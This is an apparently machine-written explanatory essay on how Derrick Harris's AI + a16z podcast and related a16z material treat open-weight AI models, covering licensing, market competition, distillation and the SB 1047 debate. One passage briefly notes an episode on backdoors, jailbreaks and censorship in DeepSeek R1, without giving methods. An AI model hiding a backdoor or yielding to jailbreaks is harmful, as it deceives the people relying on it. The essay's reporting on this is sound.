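# Open models and open-source AI in Derrick Harris's AI + a16z interviews

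## The podcast, its host and the meanings of "open"

*AI + a16z* is a podcast about artificial intelligence from Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm better known as a16z. It launched in April 2024 with Derrick Harris, an editor at the firm, as host. Many of its interviews are about open AI models. Their developers let anyone download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and change how it behaves. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a paid interface.

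The firm's partners and their guests argue on the show that open models keep the AI market competitive, that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the models themselves, and that openness makes AI safer. The dispute continued after most of the interviews, and in July 2026 the firm's co-founder was still defending open models against what Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, call "the growing push to restrict" them.

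### Harris and the show

Harris trained as a journalist and then as a lawyer. According to his a16z biography, he made his name covering cloud computing, data and AI at Gigaom, a technology news site. He then moved into content marketing for software companies and ran editorial work for Tanzu, a cloud software unit of VMware. At a16z, an investment firm, he manages what two investment teams publish, one for computing infrastructure and one for "American Dynamism", the firm's label for defence and other industries of national interest. He still held that job in late 2025. On the show he mostly asks questions, and the arguments come from the people he interviews.

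When a16z (2024) introduced the podcast, it promised "our thinking on AI", on topics from the infrastructure behind large models to the use of AI in hiring. The podcast airs the firm's own views and those of people it likes talking to. One of the first two full episodes was a panel on open-source AI, and the other covered how businesses buy language models.

Harris hosted the podcast for less time than its billing suggests. *Explore every episode of the podcast AI + a16z*, a page in the My Podcast Data directory, reproduces the notes to each episode from April 2024 to June 2025. He appears most weeks in the spring and summer of 2024, often with a partner of the firm. The last interview he evidently conducted is dated 25 October 2024. After that, his name still appears among the links under some episodes, but other people speak in them. In 2026 the partners Martin Casado, Matt Bornstein and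 Yoko Li led many of the conversations, and several episodes were repeats from other companies' podcasts. Play Podcasts' *AI + a16z* still lists Harris as the publisher, but he does not speak in the episodes that moon.fm lists from March to 19 May 2026. He seems to have stopped hosting, though neither he nor the firm appears to have announced it.

These are the episodes that bear most directly on open models:

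| Harris took part | Date | Subject | Guests | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 19 Apr 2024 | Hardware for running AI on personal devices | Anjney Midha (a16z) | Harris |
| Yes | 3 May 2024 | Security of open-source software | Feross Aboukhadijeh (Socket) | Harris, Joel de la Garza |
| Yes | 17 May 2024 | The generative AI market | Guido Appenzeller, Matt Bornstein (a16z) | Harris |
| Yes | May or June 2024 | California's bill SB 1047 | Anjney Midha | Harris |
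| Yes | 25 Oct 2024 | The Nobel Prizes for AI research | Anjney Midha | Harris |
| No | 12 Apr 2024 | Panel on open-source AI | Jim Zemlin, Mitchell Baker, Percy Liang | Anjney Midha |
| No | 24 May 2024 | Open models and their regulation | Arthur Mensch (Mistral) | Anjney Midha |
| No | 2 Aug 2024 | Testing AI products for weaknesses | Ian Webster (Promptfoo) | Anjney Midha |
| No | 16 Aug 2024 | Open image models | Founders of Black Forest Labs | Anjney Midha |
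| No | 27 Sep 2024 | Training models over the internet | Bowen Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle (Nous Research) | Anjney Midha |
| No | 28 Feb 2025 | DeepSeek and security | Ian Webster, Dylan Ayrey, Brian Long | Joel de la Garza |
| No | 5 Mar 2025 | How DeepSeek's model works | None | Guido Appenzeller, Marco Mascorro |
| No | 25 Nov 2025 | American reliance on Chinese open models | Beyang Liu (Sourcegraph) | Martin Casado, Guido Appenzeller |
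| No | 17 Feb 2026 | Open and closed models in products | Ankur Goyal (Braintrust) | Martin Casado |

Harris's name also stands in the credits of the April 2024 panel, but Midha ran the discussion.

A few of these are not straightforwardly episodes of *AI + a16z*. The interview about SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of very large models, is the longest statement of the firm's position on regulation. a16z credits it to its main podcast, and the *AI + a16z* feed for those months does not include it. Midha's conversation with Mensch also first appeared on the main podcast, in December 2023, and *AI + a16z* replayed it over a holiday weekend. *DeepSeek, Reasoning Models, and the Future of LLMs* (Appenzeller and Mascorro, 2025) is a video explainer released under the *AI + a16z* label but never on the audio feed.

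The table also shows how much of the case for openness comes from Midha, then a general partner at the firm, rather than from Harris. Midha appears in eight of the fourteen episodes, five times as an interviewer and three times as a guest.

### What a model must release to count as open

Speakers on the show use the phrase "open source" loosely. Aboukhadijeh wants to use language models to scan "all the open source code that exists", by which he means ordinary software packages. In *Safety in Numbers*, Midha and Mensch (2023) present Mistral 7B as an "open-source language model", meaning that anyone can download the weights. The notes to the market episode use "open models" and "open source LLMs" interchangeably.

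An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever else its developer withholds. The strict standard for open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it, without asking permission. So that others can modify the system properly, the developer must also provide the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data that they cannot lawfully share, an exception that some open-source veterans considered too lenient.

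None of the three model families that matter most in these interviews meets that standard, and they miss it by different distances.

Meta's Llama models fall furthest short of the definition. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 under its own licence, which prohibited certain uses and required companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Until Llama 3.1, a year later, users also could not use the model's output to improve a competing language model. These terms don't allow use for "any purpose", and Meta also kept the training data private.

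Mistral, a French company, offered more permissive terms. It released Mistral 7B in September 2023 and a larger model, Mixtral, that December, both under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people sell what they build and requires little more than a copyright notice. It did not publish the models' training data, and Mistral Large, released in February 2024, was closed at launch.

DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that startled American AI companies in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Sinofsky and Casado (2025) point out in *DeepSeek* that users could read these steps and that the model came with an MIT licence, which is about as permissive as a licence can be. DeepSeek also described its training method in a paper, but it did not release its training data.

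So a model can have a very permissive licence and still be quite opaque. Programmers devised the MIT and Apache licences for code, which people share in the same form that they edit. A developer can fine-tune a model's weights, that is, train the finished model further on new data, but nobody can use the weights alone to work out what the model originally learned from or to rebuild it from scratch. A few models meet the full standard, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Both are research projects, and neither appears in the notes to these episodes.

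How much this matters depends on the argument. A start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI needs good weights and a licence that allows commercial use, and can do without the training data. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards needs only the weights. But the claim that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults depends on the strict sense of "open", and is only partly true of R1 and Llama.

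Mitchell Baker, then executive chair of Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, proposed a way to deal with this muddle. *Making the Most of Open Source AI* (Zemlin, Baker and colleagues, 2024), published in April, records a discussion held that February, eight months before the Open Source Initiative settled its definition. Baker recalled that the early open-source movement had fought bitterly over licences, yet had one canonical definition and could accept people who departed from it to different degrees. She wanted the same for AI, "a open something, not open source, but open". The community would agree on what counts as fully open, define some levels below that, and unite around what its members had in common. She expected the fight over whether "maximalism is the one true way" to continue. She also thought AI brought much more pressure than early open source had faced, so a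 movement that could not tolerate degrees of openness would do badly.

The Open Source Initiative has since defined the top of Baker's range, but the middle is still vague. "Open-weight" covers both R1, which has hardly any conditions, and Llama, which has many, and developers keep trying new terms. In December 2026, Lambert (2026) spent a segment of *Podcast #21* comparing open licences with revenue-share licences, under which a developer takes a share of what others earn from its model.

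Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, the non-profit home of the Linux operating system, thought vagueness did the most harm in policymaking. He told the panel that open-source communities are good at many things, but not at "explaining collectively to policy makers in simple terms". He wanted them to show lawmakers that AI is built in layers, some more open than others, and to ask whether too few companies control the chips, the basic software or the data. He also suggested doing a little early work on the concerns regulators were most likely to act on. (The third panellist, Percy Liang of Stanford, spoke mainly about misuse.) Zemlin has a point, and it applies to the podcast too. A legislator who hears a16z's partners call Llama "open source" will not learn from the phrase that Meta reserved the right to refuse its largest competitors a licence.

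### Who had money in the argument

a16z makes its living from shares in technology companies, and several of the guests who praised openness ran companies it had funded. It led Mistral's financing round in December 2023, and Midha's interview with Mensch went up that same month. It led the first round of Black Forest Labs, which makes image models and releases the weights of some of them. The founders came on the show about two weeks after announcing that money, in August 2024. Promptfoo, which makes open-source tools for testing AI products, had raised its seed round from the firm a few weeks before Webster's first appearance. For Socket, the notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast AI + a16z* link to the firm's own post, "Investing in Socket". Listeners do get a general warning that a16z "may maintain investments in the companies discussed", but it doesn't name the companies.

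Since 2023, the firm has also given Open Source AI Grants to independent developers and small groups, taking no shares in return. The first recipients included Nous Research, whose researchers came on the show a year later, and the programmers behind vLLM, free software for running models efficiently. The vLLM programmers returned in January 2026 as founders of Inferact, a company a16z had by then invested in.

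None of this makes the arguments wrong, and the firm's interests are mixed. a16z has also invested in companies that release no weights, such as Safe Superintelligence, and its partners were enthusiastic about R1, which came out of a Chinese hedge fund rather than their portfolio. The larger interest is probably indirect. a16z owns stakes in many start-ups that build on other people's models, and those start-ups do better when good models are cheap and no single supplier can cut them off. That would give a16z a reason to favour open weights even without its investment in Mistral.

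### The missing opponent

In the episode notes from the launch to May 2026, which cover nearly the whole feed, no guest argues for restricting the release of weights. Some guests came from companies that sell closed models, but Sam Altman of OpenAI discussed his company's strategy, and David Soria Parra of Anthropic explained a protocol for connecting models to other software. The closest to a warning is *What DeepSeek Means for Cybersecurity* (Long, Ayrey and colleagues, 2025), in which Webster describes the hidden backdoors, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and censorship that users of R1 might encounter. He discusses how users can protect themselves, not whether DeepSeek should have released the model.

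This evidence is limited, because the notes summarise conversations that often run past forty minutes in a few paragraphs, and a16z writes them to attract listeners. A guest could easily have conceded something that the notes leave out. The firm does talk to people who worry about AI. Later in 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, appeared on MTS, another a16z show, though to discuss a hacking incident involving AI agents. Still, it would be odd for a sustained case against releasing weights to leave no trace in the notes for some hundred episodes, so the podcast almost certainly doesn't include one.

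## The argument that open models keep AI competitive

The podcast's case that open models protect competition comes in pieces, from Appenzeller, Midha and Jeffrey Quesnelle of the open-source AI group Nous Research. Put together, it has three premises:

1. No laboratory can get a lasting lead by owning better data.
2. Outsiders can build on expensive training that someone else paid for.
3. Companies will keep releasing strong open models.

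If all three claims hold, a start-up never has to accept the price and terms OpenAI or Anthropic sets, because it can run or improve an open model that is nearly as good. The claim about supply is the weakest, and the other two matter much less without it.

### Why data gives no lasting lead

In May 2024, publishers were selling AI companies licences to their archives. *Open Models and Maturation* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and Harris, 2024) discusses whether these deals gave buyers an advantage that rivals couldn't copy. Appenzeller thought they didn't, because a licensed book yields "a fraction of a million tokens" (the word fragments that language models read) and developers wanted to train on 50 trillion.

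If a book averages 100,000 tokens, 50 trillion tokens is equivalent to 500 million books. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had produced about 130 million distinct titles, so even a lab that licensed every one would have roughly a quarter of the tokens it needed. Labs therefore rely on the public internet, where, as Appenzeller put it, "everybody trains on the same data set".

This argument is convincing for bulk data, but some data is worth far more per token than an average web page. In June 2025 Bornstein interviewed Manu Sharma, who runs the data-labelling company Labelbox. According to the notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast AI + a16z*, they discussed how value had moved from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, to post-training, which teaches it to do particular jobs well. Labelbox recruits coders, health workers and other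 professionals for this second stage. Although a lab can't buy trillions of exclusive tokens, it can commission a few hundred thousand exclusive examples of expert work, which might well put it some months ahead. Appenzeller's calculation also leaves out chips and researchers, and a rich lab can outbid its rivals for both.

### Building on what others paid for

Midha made the next part of the argument in the October 2024 episode on the Nobel Prizes, when asked whether good research would come from outside the big universities and companies. He admitted that the most important work seemed to need more resources than a small team has, and that he had heard people dismiss open-source contributions as "cute". But he argued that independent researchers don't have to pay for pre-training. They can "leverage the millions of dollars that the Llama team spent" and apply the result to data that nobody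 has tried.

"Millions" understates the cost of training a large model. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Fine-tuning such a model costs a tiny fraction of that, and Nous Research built several of its Hermes models by fine-tuning Llama.

Businesses were slower to see the appeal. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey for a16z, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that most companies were getting less out of fine-tuning than a year earlier, because newer models did nearly as well with a long, careful prompt. Interest has grown since. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, published in October 2026, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, described a new "open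 post-training economy" and countless companies that wanted to own their models.

So Midha was right that outsiders can do a lot with a model someone else has pre-trained, but they can only start from the latest one that somebody has chosen to release openly.

### "What if we don't get Llama 4?"

Quesnelle raised that worry with Midha in September 2024, in *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024). He called the possible loss of Llama 4 "an actual existential threat". He said closed models would keep improving and groups like his "would be dead in the water". Nous couldn't train a replacement because it didn't have 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips then standard for the job. It had many volunteers willing to lend their chips, but only the internet connected those chips.

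The internet is far too slow for ordinary training. When many chips train one model, each processes a different batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of how much to change each weight. The chips then average their gradients before the next step so that their copies of the model stay identical. A model with a billion weights has a billion numbers in its gradient, and the chips must exchange them at each of many thousands of steps.

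DisTrO, short for "distributed training over the internet", cuts this traffic. Nous published its results in August 2024 without the method, but Peng, Quesnelle and Diederik Kingma described the underlying technique, DeMo, a few months later. It works roughly like this:

1. Each chip keeps its own running average of recent gradients and does not share it.
2. The chip runs that average through a transform similar to the one in JPEG image compression, and picks out the few components that carry most of the change.
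3. It sends only those components to the other chips and subtracts them from its own average.
4. All the chips combine what they have received and make the same update. Whatever a chip held back stays in its average, and goes out later if it grows large enough.

In its technical report, Nous tested DisTrO on a model with 1.2 billion weights, using 32 H100s. Traffic per step fell from 74.4 gigabytes to 86.8 megabytes, a factor of 857, and the model learned at least as well as one trained normally. A 100-megabit home connection would take about seven seconds to carry each step's traffic, instead of more than an hour and a half. Willison (2024), in *NousResearch/DisTrO*, quoted the group's broader claim of "three to four orders of magnitude", though the measured saving fell a little short of a thousandfold. He thought that, if DisTrO worked as advertised, thousands of home users might contribute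 to a single model.

They would also be limited by memory. DisTrO reduces the traffic between machines, but each participant still needs enough memory for a full copy of the model, and a home computer can't hold a model anywhere near the size of the best ones.

Nous has since trained respectable models this way, but they are well below the frontier. In December 2024 it trained a 15-billion-weight model over the internet, on machines lent by cloud companies such as Oracle, not by hobbyists. In May 2025 it began training a 40-billion-weight model called Consilience, about a tenth the size of the largest Llama 3.1. For Hermes 4.3, released in December 2025, Nous did the post-training over the internet but still relied on a model that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had pre-trained and given away.

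### What DeepSeek did, and what it cost

The strongest support for the claim about supply came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. In their March explainer, Appenzeller and Mascorro described how DeepSeek's models work and concluded that reasoning models "appear to be the future of large language models". DeepSeek's papers describe how R1 was made.

DeepSeek started from V3, a conventional language model it had released a month earlier. It gave the model maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. This first version, R1-Zero, had no human-written solutions to copy, yet its score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. But its reasoning was difficult to read and switched between languages. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek first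 trained V3 on a few thousand clear worked examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 good examples, fine-tuned V3 on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, along with six smaller models it had made by training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's output. Three months earlier, Midha had described outsiders improving Meta's model, but in this case the outsider was a Chinese lab.

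The figure of under $6 million often given as the cost of R1 covers only the official training run of V3. DeepSeek calculated it as $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said plainly that it left out earlier research and experiments. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000 more, according to a paper the company published in *Nature* in September 2025. Neither figure includes salaries or the purchase of chips. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, though the machines had other uses.

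A newcomer with $6 million could not have produced R1. DeepSeek's release of the weights matters more for competition than the cost of the final training run, because it let newcomers use R1 without having to produce it themselves.

### Meta leaves and comes back

Meta did release two versions of Llama 4 in April 2025, to a poor reception, but held back the largest. It then kept its next flagship, Muse Spark, closed, as Quesnelle had feared it would do with Llama 4.

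Meta took its first step back towards open models in August 2026 with a small model, described in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October it released the weights of a version of its flagship. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta gives the model's size as 816 billion weights and promises that it will run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Chen (2026) notes in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that large companies need a separate licence. Lambert thinks the model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already released version 1.3. A few days before the October release, Meta had also unveiled a stronger closed family, Muse Wonder. Meta is therefore giving away an older model, which is useful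 to a start-up but unlikely to threaten Meta.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept supplying open models. Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that would beat the best Western one if Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, were excluded. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, blames the gap on a shortage of skilled people. "It's not money, it's talent, man," he said in a discussion quoted by Lambert (2026) in *Interconnects*. He thinks most of the best American researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and a hundred start-ups share the rest. He rates Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, about as skilled as the leading American labs but short of computing power.

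That explains the weakness of American open models better than it explains why Chinese companies give theirs away. The most likely reason is that the Chinese companies were behind. A challenger with few foreign customers can win users and a reputation by releasing weights, whereas OpenAI would be giving away its product. If so, a Chinese lab that caught up might well stop releasing its weights.

### How far behind open models are

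In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models in days. He counted back from the release of each open model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
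|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

The lag grows again until the next release. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

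Other measures show open models further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months, from the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking and other cybersecurity skills. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* offers a reason the estimates vary. A closed lab jumps ahead with an advance such as reasoning, then others work out how it did so and close the gap until the next jump.

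Appenzeller's conclusion still holds in a modified form. No closed lab keeps an ability to itself for long, but closed labs as a group have stayed two to six months ahead of open models since 2024. Whether this protects competition depends on how much customers will pay for that lead. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, called the contest "primarily economic" for this reason, and pointed to coding agents as the first large market where buyers kept paying a substantial premium for the better model.

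### The dispute over distillation

Distillation from closed models may be part of the reason open models perform nearly as well. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities, though its developer still has to pay for pre-training.

American labs, including Anthropic, have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of service and have published accounts of their defences against it.

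Distillation is a common technique, and DeepSeek used it to make its six small models. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August called it "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation", and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. The letter also accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a fair concern.

Distillation is awkwardly similar to Midha's example of Llama, since in both cases one company pays for the training and another builds on it. The difference is that Meta agreed, so one can consistently praise Llama's release and condemn distillation. But if distillation accounts for much of the Chinese labs' progress, then open models stay close partly by learning from closed ones, and better defences would widen the gap. It's too soon to see any such effect, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only three weeks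 after Anthropic described its defences in October.

### Who uses open models

a16z's own survey gave the argument little help in 2025. Wang and colleagues asked 100 chief information officers which models their companies used, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dominated. Some 23% had OpenAI's o3 reasoning model in production, against 3% for DeepSeek. Open models did better at larger companies, which often wanted to keep data on their own machines, but buyers mostly chose them where cost mattered a great deal. Even there, cheap closed models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were taking business. The market looked competitive all the same, with 37% of companies using five or more models. Most of that competition was between closed suppliers.

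The 2026 figures in Mozilla's report look very different. In its developer survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer picks, eight of the top ten models by volume in August were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Price is part of the attraction. The best open model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a leading index, at 30% of the price.

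These numbers probably overstate the use of open models. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, and OpenRouter's data covers customers who like to shop around and leaves out those who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla also found that developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Still, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a shift this large.

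Open models don't guarantee low prices either, and they can't create much price competition while chips are this scarce. In August, DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output. An open licence keeps prices down mainly because, in principle, any company with chips can host the same weights and charge less. But Lambert observed in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much computing capacity that the companies hosting open models struggled to get enough, and had little reason to cut their margins.

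### Who pays for the next one

Open models therefore depend on companies that release them for their own reasons. Nvidia, for example, told Lambert in *Why NVIDIA builds open models* that it builds its Nemotron models partly to learn how to design better computer systems and partly to support the developers who use its chips. Economists call this strategy of giving away one product to sell more of another "commoditising a complement". Lambert argued on Interconnects in March 2026 that the strategy "starts to break down" as the cost of models rises from $100 million towards $1 trillion.

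A sponsor can also change its mind. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, Lambert expected much of the company's funding for open models to end. Within weeks, Nvidia had announced another Nemotron for early 2027, and Amazon, which had shut its advanced AI lab in July, had unexpectedly introduced Ergo. The supply of open models can recover as suddenly as it fails, which is encouraging but gives companies little to rely on.

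a16z's 2026 interviews mostly answer a different question. Horowitz and colleagues discussed what would happen if a handful of labs came to dominate, and Horowitz argued that open source was critical for security, innovation and competition. Those are reasons to want open models, and they don't tell us who will fund them. The firm's policy staff come closer. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, expect start-ups and researchers worldwide to build on open tools because they are cheap and easy to modify. Whoever supplies those tools would gain a great deal of influence, which gives governments as well as companies a motive to pay.

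In *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, discussed sending each task to whichever specialised model suits it. If customers did that routinely, a developer could make money from a model that was excellent at one job, without matching OpenAI's spending. This is plausible for narrow, repetitive work, but it helps less with the long and varied tasks for which buyers have been paying extra.

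Lambert also appeared on an a16z show, where the partner Lisha Li asked him how durable the closed labs' lead was. He supports open models, but his views offer the firm little reassurance. In his November essay, he wrote that the only lasting solution was an American open-model company at the true frontier, and none yet exists. For now, Amazon, Meta and Moonshot are trying to make money from open models by asking large commercial users for separate terms or a share of revenue. Lambert wants to know whether this brings in much money, and his co-host Florian Brand doubts that Amazon will even notice the income from Ergo. If Brand is right, the next open model will depend on what else these companies have to sell.

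## The argument for regulating uses of AI, not models

In June 2024 Harris interviewed Midha about SB 1047, the California bill on very large AI models. The state senate had just passed it by 32 votes to 1, and the assembly was due to vote in August. a16z released the audio, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), on 6 June and an edited text, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), two weeks later. The text attributes every question to "a16z", but Harris is the only other speaker named on the episode page, so he probably asked them, though an editor may have changed the wording.

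Midha argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI and leave the makers of models alone. Several of his objections depend on the bill's wording at the time.

### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its 5 June version, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. No model then on the market met both tests. The bill required the developer of a covered model to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and write and follow a safety protocol.

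The protocol had to include tests for "hazardous capabilities". A capability was hazardous if it would make it much easier to kill large numbers of people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was also hazardous if it would make it much easier to do at least $500 million of damage, through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or through acts by a model that would be crimes if a human committed them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Developers who could give reasonable assurance that a model had no such capabilities were exempt from most of these duties. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones.

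The wording changed a good deal over the summer:

| | Senate version, May 2024 | Amended version, 5 June | Final version, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | The same, plus expensive fine-tunes of covered models |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has none | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks |
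| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| When a fine-tuner becomes responsible | Never | Above 25% of the original computing | At 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |

The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, also required yearly outside audits. It dropped the exemption and replaced a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member board. Anthropic had asked for the division to be removed.

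### Models as neutral tools

Midha called models "neutral pieces of technology", no different from databases. Criminals might use them to work faster and on a larger scale, he said, but their methods, such as targeted phishing and deepfakes, were the same as before. Arthur Mensch of Mistral had made a similar argument to him, which a16z quotes in its notes to *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024). Mensch compared a language model to a programming language, because companies use it to build applications. He thought people were confusing the model with the application, and saw "no point in regulating something that is neutral in itself".

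This comparison works for most of what businesses do with a model, but much less well for the harms in the bill. A programming language doesn't teach its user any biology, and someone who wants to write malware in Python still has to know how. A capable enough model might supply the missing expertise. The bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, a test that roughly matches what researchers call marginal risk. So if Midha was right that models only speed up familiar crimes, developers' tests should show that, and the bill would have required little more of the developers. The final version also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

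Neutrality also doesn't settle whom to regulate. Cars, medicines and explosives all have good and bad uses, and the law puts duties on the companies that make them as well as on the people who use them. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote the bill, made this point in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), an interview for the Lawfare podcast. He agreed that using a model to do something terrible should be illegal, but he also wanted developers to make their models less likely to help shut down the power grid if they reasonably could. He added that people who told him to regulate applications were also opposing the bills that did so.

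In a letter answering Wiener that August, a16z (2024) argued that the worst uses of AI were already crimes. Federal law forbids making bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks, with or without AI. That's true, but prosecution comes after the attack. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that once a dangerous system exists, there is "no way to enforce" limits on its use. He overstates this a little, since a company selling access to a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off customers, though a developer who has released the weights can't. Regulating uses makes good sense for fraud or discrimination, where there is usually someone to sue and the damage is repairable. It offers much less protection against an attack that kills thousands of people.

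### A threshold that goes out of date

Midha's most technical objection was to the threshold of 10^26 operations. He compared the operations used in training to the steel used in a car, which gives some idea of the car's size but little idea of what it can do. He expected better algorithms and cheaper computing to let developers match the best models of 2024 with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Midha said "this threshold would quickly expand to cover many more models" and would burden small developers.

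He was right about efficiency. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each token. At roughly six operations per weight per token, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. V3 still beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's tests, though Llama had taken more than ten times as many operations to train.

But Midha drew the wrong conclusion from it. If efficiency triples each year, a developer who needed 10^26 operations to reach some level of ability in 2024 would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold therefore misses models that are just as capable as those it once covered.

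His prediction is consistent with the version of the bill that the Senate passed in May. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's description that spring, the definition also covered models that performed similarly to one trained on 10^26 operations, so every gain in efficiency would have brought cheaper models under the law. The amendments of 5 June removed this performance test and added a $100 million floor. The interviewer asked Midha about the floor, but neither of them mentions the test's removal in the published text.

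Cheaper computing lets more developers afford 10^26 operations, an effect the $100 million floor was meant to limit. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2024, so the two tests were roughly equivalent at first. If the price of computing halved, a run of that size would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, raising the effective threshold to 2 × 10^26 operations.

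Midha thought the cost floor had "the same fundamental flaws" as the count. He asked whether training costs included salaries, data, human feedback and earlier training runs. The June text had settled most of these questions by counting only the computing used to train the model, at average cloud prices, though a developer could still have disputed which runs to include.

a16z had a better argument in its letter, which was that spending was rising fast. It cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. More companies would surely have crossed the $100 million line as time went on. But the firm also claimed that early-stage start-ups "routinely" had training costs above it, and its evidence was that many had raised more than $100 million. Raising that much money is not the same as spending it all on the computing for one model.

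The letter's other evidence was even weaker. It pointed out that at least three models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, had used the computing in their original training, and none of them started from a covered model.

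Supporters of the bill were more worried about what the threshold would miss. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund who helped draft the bill, said on a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that some dangerous models would fall below it. He defended the threshold by comparing it to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which is somewhat arbitrary but clear to drivers. He also said that if someone could build a dangerous model for $10,000, no state law would stop it from spreading.

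That last argument is sensible, but it doesn't apply to models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which only well-funded companies can make. The final bill would have helped a little by requiring state officials to revise the operation counts every year from 2027. But they couldn't have lowered the $100 million floor, so a very capable model trained for $60 million would still have been exempt.

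### The Macintosh G4

The interviewer also said that the Apple Macintosh G4 of the 1990s had enough computing power to have counted as "a national security threat" under the bill's parameters. Midha called this "a great historical example".

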